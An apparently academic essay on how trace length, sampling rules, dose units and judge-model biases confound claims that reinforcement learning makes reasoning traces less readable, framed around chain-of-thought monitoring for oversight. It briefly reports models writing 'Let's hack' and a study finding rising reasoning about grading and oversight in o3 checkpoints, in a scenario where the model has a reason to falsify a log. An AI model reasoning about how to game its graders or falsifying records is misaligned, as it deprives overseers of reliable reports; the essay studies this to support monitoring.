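# Confounds in inferring readability trends from reinforcement learning checkpoints

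## What a claim about a readability trend asserts

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands. Developers teach models to work this way largely through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer and does not score the trace. To find out whether more of this training makes traces harder to read, researchers usually compare copies of one model from different points in its training.

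### How the training works

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a convenient example, because its developers used reinforcement learning alone and published the settings. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe it, the model receives a question in mathematics, coding or logic and writes 16 separate attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the submitted code against test cases. A correct attempt earns a reward, and there is a smaller matter of format: the model also earns credit for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags. The training algorithm then scores each attempt against the others on the same question:

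advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and that all 16 have the right format. The mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) similarly describes the training of another reasoning model, Kimi K1.5, as depending largely on whether the trace ends in a correct answer.

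DeepSeek-AI counts one update on 32 questions, or 512 traces, as a step, and trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. A researcher can later load a checkpoint and have it answer questions as the model would have at that point in training. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of mid-trace changes of reasoning, used this method carefully. It took a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 0 to step 950 and gave all 20 the same 500 mathematics problems under the same token limits.

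### Why overseers want readable traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful information in a trace. On hard tasks a model needs the trace as working memory, because it cannot carry a long chain of intermediate results any other way. Even when it does not need to, a model often writes down what it is about to do, sometimes as explicitly as "Let's hack". An automated monitor can read the trace and flag such passages before the model acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the trace can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

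Monitoring depends on a reader who can follow the text. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if monitorability degrades during training, developers might prefer to use an earlier checkpoint. If the apparent decline were spurious, developers would be giving up the later training unnecessarily.

Readability and monitorability are related but separate. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility and coverage separately. Legibility, a term many others also use, is whether a human can follow a trace. Coverage is their term for whether the trace contains all the reasoning behind the answer. A trace in clean English that omits the decisive step is readable but of little use to a monitor.

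### Why drift is plausible

The advantage calculation above does not depend on wording, so a correct attempt in broken English, or in a mixture of English and Chinese, gets the same +1.73 as a clear one. Korbak and colleagues contrast this with older training methods, in which humans wrote or rated nearly all the text that shaped a model. Without that human influence, a model's language may drift as training is scaled up.

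There is some direct evidence that readability declines during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI found R1-Zero's traces hard to read and prone to language mixing. In a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, they tracked language consistency in the traces and found that it gradually declined over training. Language consistency is a narrow measure of readability, though, since a bilingual reader might follow the mixed traces without trouble.

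Sullivan and Koller (2026), who prove results about how far drift can go in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, state that a reward that does not penalise drift permits it but does not in itself cause it. Reinforcement learning even tends to keep a model close to where it started. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that, among the many ways to solve a new task, it favours those closest to the starting model, because it learns only from text that the model already produces with some probability. A model that starts out writing ordinary English could therefore keep doing so for a long time. Theory does not settle whether a given model will drift, so we have to compare its checkpoints to find out.

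### The dose-response argument

By analogy with medicine, the amount of reinforcement learning behind a checkpoint is its dose. The dose-response claim is that a larger dose causes a predictable change in readability. A researcher who plots readability scores against training steps, sees a downward slope and concludes that more training makes traces less readable is relying on five premises:

1. The readability score means the same thing at every checkpoint.
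2. The researcher ran all the checkpoints under the same conditions: the same questions, sampling settings, length limits and software.
3. Only the amount of reinforcement learning differed between checkpoints.
4. The checkpoints, and the traces scored from each, represent the whole run.
5. The result carries over to other models.

If any premise fails, the argument fails. The conclusion may still be true, but the plot no longer supports it.

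None of the five is safe to assume. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that earlier work defines legibility inconsistently, with some researchers relying on an AI judge and others on human annotators. Two studies can therefore report different trends from the same traces because their scores mean different things. A trend may also not carry over to other models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on identical mathematics problems, and the two models' performance moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. They measured task performance, not readability, but there is no obvious reason why side effects on wording should transfer more reliably than side effects on skill.

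A researcher can still say something true about one run of one model if the last premise fails, but not if the conditions or the scoring varied.

### Four kinds of error

A **confounder** varies along with the dose and also affects the readability score. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the average length jumped. A checkpoint from step 9,000 has had more reinforcement learning than one from step 8,000 and has also trained under the higher limit. If longer traces get worse scores, someone who compares the two directly will mistake the effect of the new limit for an effect of the extra 1,000 steps. Comparing only checkpoints from before the change, or only checkpoints from after it, avoids this.

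A **mediator** is something that the dose changes and that in turn affects the score. R1-Zero's traces also grew steadily without any change in the length limit, because longer working led to more correct answers. If longer traces are harder to follow, that growth is one way training reduces readability, and a researcher who compares only traces of equal length removes that part of the effect. Whether that is a mistake depends on the question. An overseer who has to read whole traces cares about the total effect, while a linguist who wants to know whether the language has changed should hold length fixed. In a single run, trace length can be a mediator when the reward lengthens the traces and can also transmit the effect of a confounder when an engineer raises the limit.

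A **selection effect** occurs when the rule for choosing which traces to score admits different material at different stages of training. Emmons and colleagues score only traces that end in a correct answer. This is reasonable for the finished models they studied, because a hard problem can confuse a model, and its muddled trace would then measure ability as much as transparency. But R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, so applying the rule across its checkpoints would keep fewer than a sixth of the earliest attempts and more than three quarters of the latest. The late sample would probably contain many harder problems.

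A **measurement artefact** occurs when the score changes but the property the researcher means to measure does not. On the five-level scale of Emmons and colleagues, a trace gets 0 if it is totally unintelligible or in a different language from the prompt. This rule makes sense under their assumption that the person who wrote the prompt is the first to check the trace. But it gives a clear Chinese trace on an English question the same score as gibberish. If a model switches to Chinese more often as training goes on, its average score falls, and a researcher who treats the score as a measure of coherence will report a decline that has not happened.

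### Hidden trends

Confounds can produce false reassurance as well as false alarms, though people tend to focus on the false alarms. The selection rule above can produce either.

In an invented example, traces for easy problems average 95 out of 100 on a readability score, traces for hard problems average 80, and training changes neither average. At an early checkpoint, 90% of the correct answers are to easy problems, so the average over correct answers is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 93.5. At a late checkpoint, the model solves many more hard problems and the correct answers are split evenly between easy and hard, so the plotted average falls 6 points to 87.5 even though the average for each difficulty is unchanged.

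Now suppose that training does lower readability by 6 points on every problem, leaving easy traces at 89 and hard ones at 74. This time the early sample is evenly split between easy and hard problems, with an average of 87.5. By the late checkpoint, the traces for hard problems are so long that most hit the test's token limit and never reach an answer. The rule drops them, and 90% of the remaining traces come from easy problems. The average is still 0.9 × 89 + 0.1 × 74 = 87.5, so the plot is flat despite the decline. Scoring each checkpoint on the same problems, and reporting easy and hard ones separately, would expose the error in both cases.

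Masking occurred in DeepSeek-AI's 7-billion-parameter experiment. Language consistency stayed stable throughout training when they added a reward for keeping the trace in the target language, but deteriorated without it. Someone who had only the checkpoints from the run with the extra reward, and did not know about that reward, would conclude that rewarding correct answers has no effect on language.

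### Units of dose

The horizontal axis needs as much care as the score. Most checkpoint studies count steps, but the size of a step varies. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use 768 traces per batch in their standard setup. Cheng and colleagues use 8,192 traces per step and split them into four smaller updates. DeepSeek-AI count each update as a separate step.

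| Setup | Questions × attempts | Traces per step | Traces in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-AI | 32 × 16 | 512 | 512,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues | 48 × 16 | 768 | 768,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 512 × 16 | 8,192 | 8,192,000 |

Even with a fixed batch size, the number of tokens a model generates over a given number of training steps depends on the length of its traces. At 512 traces per step, 1,000 steps produce 512,000 traces. That is about 1 billion tokens if the average trace has 2,000 tokens, and about 8 billion if it has 16,000. A run with fewer steps can therefore generate more tokens. For example, 500 steps at 16,000 tokens per trace produce about 4 billion tokens, four times as many as 1,000 steps at 2,000 tokens per trace.

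Generated tokens are a better unit for comparing runs, but they overstate the amount of training when many of them provide no learning signal. If all 16 attempts at a question are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the reward contributes nothing to the update. A model trained on problems far too hard for it can therefore generate billions of tokens and barely change.

Claims about the largest models tend to measure reinforcement learning in compute, usually in GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues, for instance, cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3. GPU-hours measure the hardware time a run uses, which depends on the size of the model and the efficiency of the system. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took about 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps on a model with 8 billion parameters. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours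 and 10,400 steps on a model with some 660 billion parameters, using a different type of chip. The two compute figures are almost equal, but I would hesitate to say that the two models received equal doses of reinforcement learning.

Within a single run, the choice of unit matters less. Steps, tokens and compute can only go up, so switching between them cannot turn a fall into a rise. It can change the shape of the curve, and so affect any claim that the decline is speeding up or levelling off. Cheng and colleagues compared steps and GPU-hours for task performance and reached similar conclusions with both. GPU-hours per step rose as their traces lengthened, but the logarithms of GPU-hours and steps rose roughly together.

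The remaining candidate is the distance between the trained model and its starting point. Researchers usually express it as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes text from the starting model and averages the logarithm of the ratio of its probability before training to its probability after. If the starting model chooses between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10% and the trained model with 50% each, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Distance measures how much the model has changed, regardless of how much training that took. Shenfeld and colleagues found that distance predicted the loss of earlier skills better than the size of the weight changes did. In their language-model experiments, a curve fitted to distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The link looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which reports a correlation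 of 0.52 and cases where a larger distance did not lead to more forgetting.

Distance from the starting model has a more basic defect in studies of readability, because it is a result of training and includes any change in wording. Sullivan and Koller define language drift itself as a KL divergence, though from human language instead of the starting model. A plot of readability against distance therefore has partly the same quantity on both axes and will tend to show a relation whatever the cause. The KL values in training logs can also mislead. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model in its KL term with the latest version every 400 steps, so the term measured distance from a recent copy, not from the starting model. If a study reports steps, traces per step and average trace length at each checkpoint, readers can calculate the dose in tokens. The study can then also report distance as a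 description of what the training did.

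## How growing trace length changes the count of unreadable traces

Trace length at each checkpoint affects the readability score as well as the dose. One way to score a checkpoint is by its per-trace rate, the share of its traces that contain at least one unreadable passage. A longer trace has more places where such a passage can begin, so if traces grow during training, the per-trace rate can rise even if the model's language hasn't changed.

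### A trend made by length alone

Assume that a researcher has a perfect detector, which finds every unreadable passage and never flags a readable one. Assume also that each token starts an unreadable passage with the same small probability p, regardless of what came before it. A trace of L tokens is clean only if none of its tokens starts such a passage, which happens with probability (1 − p)^L. All other traces contain at least one:

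per-trace rate = 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 1 in 20,000, the share of unreadable traces is 4.9% at 1,000 tokens, 39.3% at 10,000 and 63.2% at 20,000. Across three successive checkpoints with these trace lengths, unreadable traces would go from rare to a clear majority, even though the per-token rate (unreadable passages divided by tokens written) stayed at 1 in 20,000. A more accurate detector would not change this, because the detector in this example already makes no mistakes.

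The per-trace rate can also stay the same while readability declines. Suppose p doubles during training, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, while traces shrink from 10,000 tokens to 5,000. The per-trace rate is 39.3% both before and after. When p is small, the rate depends almost entirely on p × L, the expected number of unreadable passages in a trace, which is 0.5 in both cases.

Readers can estimate p from a published study's figures using p ≈ −ln(1 − rate) ÷ L. If a study reports that the share of unreadable traces rose from 10% to 34% while the traces grew from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, p is about 1 in 19,000 at both checkpoints, so length accounts for the whole rise.

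This shortcut works only if the traces within each checkpoint have roughly similar lengths. If half the traces have 1,000 tokens and half have 19,000, the average is 10,000 and the shortcut gives a per-trace rate of 39.3%. The actual rate is 33.1%, because a very long trace counts only once however many bad passages it contains. A checkpoint with more varied lengths can therefore look more readable than another with the same average length.

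Accuracy also affects the per-trace rate, because wrong answers tend to be longer. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) measured a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. On AIME 2024, its responses averaged 6,953 tokens when correct and 14,576 when wrong. With p at 1 in 20,000, traces of those lengths have per-trace rates of 29.4% and 51.8%. If training raised accuracy from 20% to 80% and changed nothing else, the overall rate would fall from 47% to 34%, and the model would seem to be learning to write more clearly.

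### Why traces get longer or shorter

The simplest explanation for growing traces, which DeepSeek-AI gave for R1-Zero, is that longer working more often leads to a correct answer on hard problems. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) compares response lengths before and after reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model that judges other models' answers. Lengths rose most on reasoning questions, barely changed on chat and fell slightly on safety questions. Researchers who test the same checkpoints on different questions can therefore find different length trends, and so different readability trends.

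Length also grows on problems that do not need it. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked problems that a model already solved on every attempt. Such problems give no learning signal, so their own rewards do not favour longer answers. The answers still lengthened, though less than on hard problems. The paper attributes this to habits that are useful under uncertainty, such as stopping to reconsider, carrying over from hard problems to easy ones.

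Another cause is the formula for the loss, the quantity that training minimises. R1-Zero's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), divides each attempt's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the attempt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division biases length. In the earlier case of 4 correct attempts out of 16, a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. If that attempt has 1,000 tokens, each token gets a penalty of 0.00058. If it has 10,000 tokens, each gets a tenth of that, so training discourages long wrong answers less. Among correct attempts, the tokens of shorter answers are reinforced more strongly. The model therefore learns to write shorter answers when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

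To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with a modified version, Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed. Under Dr. GRPO, length still rose with reward but did not keep growing in this way, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter. But Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. Liu and colleagues also found the division by response length in all five open-source implementations they checked of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), although the published PPO formula does not contain it.

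Fatemi and colleagues dispute this explanation but also predict longer responses. They point out that a longer attempt has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. In their account, when an attempt has a negative advantage, training can reduce the loss by making the token that ends the response less probable, so the model is more likely to keep writing next time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5, and its responses grew longer as the loss fell. Under GRPO, unsolvable problems don't have this effect because they give no learning signal.

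According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias is modest in GRPO, where the contributions of right and wrong attempts roughly balance within a step, and stronger in GSPO, a variant that weights whole responses instead of single tokens. The paper also states that mostly wrong batches push length up, while mostly right ones push it down. Accuracy usually rises during a run, so this pressure could lengthen traces early and shorten them later.

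Engineers change length more directly through token limits. If the limit is too low, long attempts are cut off before they reach an answer and receive no reward, even when the reasoning is sound. Many teams therefore raise the limit in stages. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, reports that the DeepScaleR project went from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and that Skywork-OR1 went up to 32,000. A higher limit does not guarantee longer traces. In the DAPO project, the limit was 16,000 tokens, but responses settled at around 5,000.

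Other developers reward brevity. In *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), once every attempt at a question is correct, each attempt earns a higher reward for using less of its token budget. More questions meet that condition as the model improves, so the pressure to be brief grows as training continues.

Traces do not necessarily grow when there is no such reward, either. *Logic-RL* (2025) includes a run in which responses became slightly shorter while accuracy and reward rose. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing with plain GRPO. They grew out of control with an added reward for good reasoning steps but no length penalty, and stayed stable with both the reward and the penalty. In the plain GRPO run, the per-trace rate of unreadable traces would have fallen towards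 zero simply because the model had almost stopped writing traces.

### Total effect and effect at fixed length

In most of these cases length is a mediator. That includes growth caused by the loss formula, which is a real effect of training with that formula even if another formula would not cause it. A penalty or limit that stays the same throughout the run is also part of the training whose effect the researcher is measuring, but a limit that changes partway through, as R1-Zero's did, is a confounder.

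With a mediator, there are two different effects to estimate. The total effect of training is the change in readability when each checkpoint writes traces of whatever length it normally would. The effect at fixed length is the change that would remain if both checkpoints wrote traces of the same length. Suppose that traces grow from 5,000 to 15,000 tokens during a run, while p rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 15,000. The formula gives these per-trace rates:

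| Checkpoint | At 5,000 tokens | At 15,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Early (p = 1 in 20,000) | 22.1% | 52.8% |
| Late (p = 1 in 15,000) | 28.3% | 63.2% |

The early checkpoint actually writes 5,000 tokens and the late one 15,000, so the total effect is the 41-point rise from the top left to the bottom right. The rise is 6 points at a fixed 5,000 tokens and 10 points at a fixed 15,000. Because the effect at fixed length depends on the length chosen, a study that reports one should state the length it used.

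An overseer who reads whole traces needs to know the total effect. If 63% of traces now contain a passage that nobody can follow, that is a problem for the overseer even if most of the increase came from length. Long traces are hard to read even without garbled passages. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to find errors in reasoning traces complained that many were too long, repetitive and badly organised, and said they struggled to form a coherent picture of them. Because they raised these problems together, the study does not show how much of the difficulty was due to length alone.

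The effect at fixed length shows the linguist whether the language has changed. It is also the better guide to whether a run is heading towards a private language that no monitor could follow, since longer traces in ordinary English do not bring a run closer to one. A study that gives only one of the two numbers will mislead one of these readers.

### Ways to control for length

The easiest control is to report the per-token rate. This removes the effect of length completely if p is the same at every position, but it fails if unreadable passages tend to start late in a trace. Suppose the first 5,000 tokens are always readable and each later token has a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting an unreadable passage. Traces of 10,000 tokens then average one unreadable passage each, or 1 per 10,000 tokens. Traces of 20,000 tokens average three, or 1 per 6,667 tokens. The per-token rate is half again as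 high, although readability at any given position has not changed.

Padding distorts the per-token rate in the other direction. If a model learns to add 10,000 tokens of clear but needless checking to a 10,000-token trace, its per-token rate halves even though the trace contains just as many garbled passages. The per-token rate also doesn't show how the passages are distributed. Fifty unreadable passages in 100 traces of 10,000 tokens could affect about 39 traces, as the formula predicts, or they could all come from one trace that collapsed into nonsense. Reporting the per-trace rate as well distinguishes these cases.

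Another option is to cut all traces to the same length before scoring. In the masking example, where p doubled while traces shrank to 5,000 tokens, scoring only the first 5,000 tokens counts 22.1% of traces as unreadable before and 39.3% after, which reveals the decline in readability that the shorter traces had hidden. But this method misses anything that happens after the cut. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes typical o3 traces on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as odd but readable at the start and unreadable soon after, while R1's stay fluent throughout. This is one experienced user's impression, not a measurement, but if it is right, a short enough prefix would make the two models look more alike than they are.

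Prefixes of equal length may also contain different kinds of work. The first 2,000 tokens might contain a complete solution at an early checkpoint but do little more than restate the problem at a late one. Some traces will also be shorter than the cutoff. Dropping them shifts the sample towards harder problems, especially at the checkpoints with the shortest traces.

Sullivan and Koller used prefixes differently when they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length and asked three other models to guess the final answer from each prefix, without seeing the question. This lines up the stages of the reasoning, so that at the halfway cut the guessing models see half the working of every trace. The prefixes still differ in length, because half of a 240-token trace is 120 tokens and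 half of an 80-token trace is 40. The 256-token cap on responses keeps such differences small in absolute terms, but in a model that writes 20,000 tokens they could reach thousands of tokens.

Instead of cutting traces, a researcher can match each trace from one checkpoint with a trace of similar length from another. But traces of the same length may come from problems of different difficulty. *Anti-Length Shift* found that answers to easy problems also grow during training, so a 6,000-token trace might come from a hard problem at an early checkpoint and an easy one at a later checkpoint. If p is 1 in 10,000 on hard problems and 1 in 20,000 on easy ones throughout training, the unreadable share of matched traces falls from 45.1% to 25.9% entirely because of the matching.

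Matching on the question as well as the length avoids this. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) use a related design to test whether settings that shorten a model's reasoning make it reach an answer earlier or merely stop sooner. They compare paired runs on the same question after equal amounts of reasoning. Pairing checkpoints this strictly leaves less data. If a model used 2,000 tokens on a question before and now uses 12,000, there may be no pair to compare, and the questions that do supply pairs are those where training changed length least.

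Regression keeps all the traces and estimates what the score would be at equal length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a benchmark in which a language model judge compares two answers and tends to prefer the longer one. It treats length as a mediator and predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length difference to zero. Asking one GPT-4 model for concise or detailed answers moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it.

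The correction was a large improvement, but it did not remove all of the length effect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that another model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length its instructions asked for. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points to a possible reason. The method needs both long and short answers from every model, and the benchmark does not check for both. Checkpoints are especially likely to violate this condition. If every early trace is under 3,000 tokens and every late one is over 8,000, the data cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of training, and the regression's estimate depends on the curve the researcher assumed between those lengths.

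The shape of the curve matters even when lengths do overlap. With p at 1 in 20,000, the first 10,000 tokens add 39.3 points to the per-trace rate and the next 10,000 add only 23.9, so a straight line fits badly. The formula itself suggests a better model:

ln(−ln(1 − rate)) = ln L + ln(−ln(1 − p))

In a regression of this form, with the coefficient on ln L fixed at 1, the checkpoint effect includes only what a change in p would explain. If a coefficient well above 1 fits the data better, unreadable text may be starting late in a trace, and the regression should no longer assume a constant p.

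Because trace length is a mediator, regressing on it removes the part of the effect that passes through length, whichever curve is fitted. For the run in the table above, even a perfect regression would report a rise of only 6 or 10 points, depending on the length chosen. That is the right answer for the linguist, but it severely underestimates the change for the overseer, for whom the rise was 41 points.

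Controlling for length can also hide a decline in readability when the unreadable text itself causes the length. Fatemi and colleagues note that models sometimes get stuck in endless repetition, and they may then write until they hit the token limit. A regression would attribute the resulting decline to length and subtract the failure it should measure. Dubois and colleagues guarded against a similar problem. A developer could cut short the answers that a model did badly on, so that poor quality coincided with short length and the correction would hide it. They constrained the length coefficient slightly so that the regression would attribute such overlap to the model first.

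An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing length directly. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the same solution at four levels of wordiness while keeping the reasoning steps fixed. Average lengths range from 19 to 285 words on grade-school mathematics problems. Another condition pads the shortest version with fluent but irrelevant text until it has as many tokens as the longest. The experiment measures whether other models can finish the problem correctly, but a readability researcher could score the same kinds of text to see how much of a score is due to length. However, the rewriting model chooses the wording, so any drift in the original trace would probably disappear.

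### Two length checks

L. Bernick's *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), which examines automated readability scores, describes an experiment with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Bernick gave the model a complete reasoning trace as if the model had just written it, had it produce several answers, and compared their accuracy with the model's average on the same question without a supplied trace. GPT-4o scored the readability of the traces. Less readable traces went with more correct answers, but the effect disappeared once Bernick controlled for the length of the reasoning. Without that control, the result might have suggested that the strange passages helped the model.

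A plausible explanation is that longer traces contain more finished working, which helps the model answer, and also more text that can lower the readability score, either because it contains real lapses or because judge models react to length itself. If so, length is a confounder here rather than a mediator, since each trace was complete before the experiment began and its readability did not determine its length, so it was right to control for length. The result is still tentative. Bernick did not write up the experiment because of doubts about whether GPT-4o's scores were precise enough to support conclusions about unreadable reasoning. The experiment also used only one finished model, so it is evidence that length can create a misleading association, but not that it has done so across checkpoints.

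By contrast, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, reports a rise that longer traces do not explain. They ran scenarios from the safety organisation Apollo Research on checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning and looked for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, which they call metagaming. Metagaming concerns a trace's content rather than its readability, but trace length can confound this measurement too, because a model that writes more has more chances to mention grading. In one scenario, the model records measurements that exceed a required threshold and has a reason to falsify the log. The share of traces with metagaming rose steadily over training, reaching 54.9% late in the run, while the number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant, both per trace and per message.

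If L is constant, a change in average length can't explain an increase in the per-trace rate. The researchers didn't need regression or matching to rule it out, because the mediator happened to stay constant in their environment. They also measured a per-token rate of the kind described above by counting one unusual term, "Redwood", per 1,000 tokens. The spread of lengths could have changed even though the average was flat, but the earlier example with traces of 1,000 and 19,000 tokens suggests that more variation would tend to lower the share of unreadable traces.

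The same check would work for readability. A researcher could check whether traces became harder to read on types of question where length barely changed, as it did for chat in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. A decline in readability on those questions would be good evidence of an effect beyond length. No decline would be harder to interpret, because training may also have changed the model least on those questions.

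## How readability scores respond to length, language and subject

The per-trace formula assumed a perfect detector, but researchers use judge models, rubrics, word counts and tests on weaker models. Scores from these methods also depend on things other than readability, so they can change because training has changed a trace's length, language or notation.

### Judge models that give a single score

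The simplest way to measure readability is to prompt a judge model to rate a trace from 1 to 10, with higher scores for less readable text. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* and *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* both report such scores from GPT-4o on traces that answer GPQA questions.

When Bernick had GPT-4o rescore a stored set of R1 traces, its new scores largely matched its old ones. But when Bernick gave QwQ-32B's traces to several other judges with the same prompt, their scores differed substantially. A score therefore means little without the name of the judge, and researchers who switch judges partway through a series of checkpoints can mistake the effect of the switch for a trend in readability.

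QwQ often switches into Chinese while reasoning. Bernick asked GPT-4o-mini to translate a random sample of the non-English snippets and assess them in context, and it rated almost all of them coherent. Even so, GPT-4o was much more likely to give a high illegibility score to traces with more than 100 Chinese characters. It was also much more likely to give one to traces full of phrases such as "wait" and "hmm", in which the model doubts itself or changes its mind, though a reader can follow these traces even if they may be tiring. Reinforcement learning often teaches models to stop and reconsider, so this bias alone could make later checkpoints look less readable.

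These are correlations, and a hard question might produce Chinese text, hesitation and real incoherence in the same trace. The judge's score might then reflect only the incoherence. The judge's explanations don't settle this. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a re-run of the R1 test in which the three worst traces scored only 5, and GPT-4o's explanations for two of them mentioned repetition as a problem. Yet Bernick found no association between repetition and higher scores in QwQ's traces.

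Subject also affects the scores. Two of those three explanations cited chemical notation or naming, which a chemist would read without difficulty. Arun Jose, who designed the original test, has acknowledged feedback that the judge inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. If later checkpoints solve more chemistry problems, and the study scores only correct answers, the average could worsen because of the change in subject alone.

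### Judge accuracy on long texts

Most tests of judge models use short texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier benchmarks whose answers average between 94 and 446 tokens. Its own benchmark averages about 9,250 tokens and measures how often a judge agrees with experts. The best combination of judge and prompt reached 67% accuracy, and the average over 32 combinations was 56%.

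The researchers also sorted the texts in each of six datasets by length and compared the accuracy of four strong judges across the quartiles. Accuracy generally fell as texts got longer on scientific surveys, on one set of research reports and on Verify, a task in which the judge reads a model's long reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. On another set of research reports, accuracy was highest around the second quartile. Accuracy did not fall with length on creative writing, where some judges did better on longer texts, and it showed no clear pattern on medical reviews. Verify is the closest task to scoring a reasoning trace, but none of the six datasets measures readability, so researchers would need to repeat the test with readability ratings.

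A loss of accuracy can create a trend in either direction. Suppose that 20% of traces are unreadable at both an early and a late checkpoint. On the short early traces, the judge flags 90% of the unreadable ones and wrongly flags 5% of the readable ones. On the long late traces, these rates are 70% and 15%. The judge then flags the following shares:

early: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%

late: 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 26%

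Readability seems to decline by 4 points. If half the traces were unreadable at both checkpoints, the same judge would flag 47.5% of all traces at the early checkpoint and 42.5% at the late one, so readability would seem to improve.

Length can also raise a judge's score. Chen and colleagues describe a 12,000-token answer that covered a great deal of background but spent only a few sentences on the user's question. The judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Other texts got no valid score because the prompt exceeded the judge's input limit, and the researchers counted these cases as errors. A readability study that dropped them instead would lose its longest traces.

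### Judges that estimate a percentage

A judge can estimate how much of a trace is unreadable instead of rating it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *CLORE*, gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a mathematics problem and a response, asked each model what percentage of the response was "illegible or task-irrelevant", and averaged the answers.

Averaging the three judges' estimates reduces errors that differ between judges. If each judge's random error has a standard deviation of 6 points and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average's error is about 3.5 points. But averaging does not reduce a bias that all three judges share, such as treating coherent Chinese as garbled text. The average also hides disagreement, because estimates of 2%, 3% and 10% give the same 5% as three estimates of 5%. If an update then lowers the third judge's estimate from 10% to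 4%, the average drops to 3% even though the traces are the same.

The category also covers more than readability, because the prompt includes irrelevant digressions, however fluent, along with corrupted text and uninterpretable steps. This makes the effect of padding hard to predict. For example, a 1,000-word response with 200 garbled words scores 20%. Adding 1,000 words of clear but needless checking lowers the score to 10% if the judge classifies the checking as relevant, and raises it to 60% if not.

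Wu and colleagues wanted to make reasoning more efficient, so it suited their purpose to count illegible and irrelevant text together. During training, an editing model deleted repetitive, illegible and irrelevant passages from correct answers, and the main model learned from the edited versions. The percentage of illegible or irrelevant text then fell, but a reader can't tell how much of that fall came from removing digressions rather than from clearer language.

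### Separate ratings for readability and coverage

Emmons and colleagues include worked examples in their prompt for rating legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. A complete German solution to an English question gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A bare line of correct arithmetic for the hypotenuse of a triangle gets 4 for legibility but 3 for coverage, because it does not mention the Pythagorean theorem. Verbosity and wrong turns do not lower a trace's scores as long as a person can follow it.

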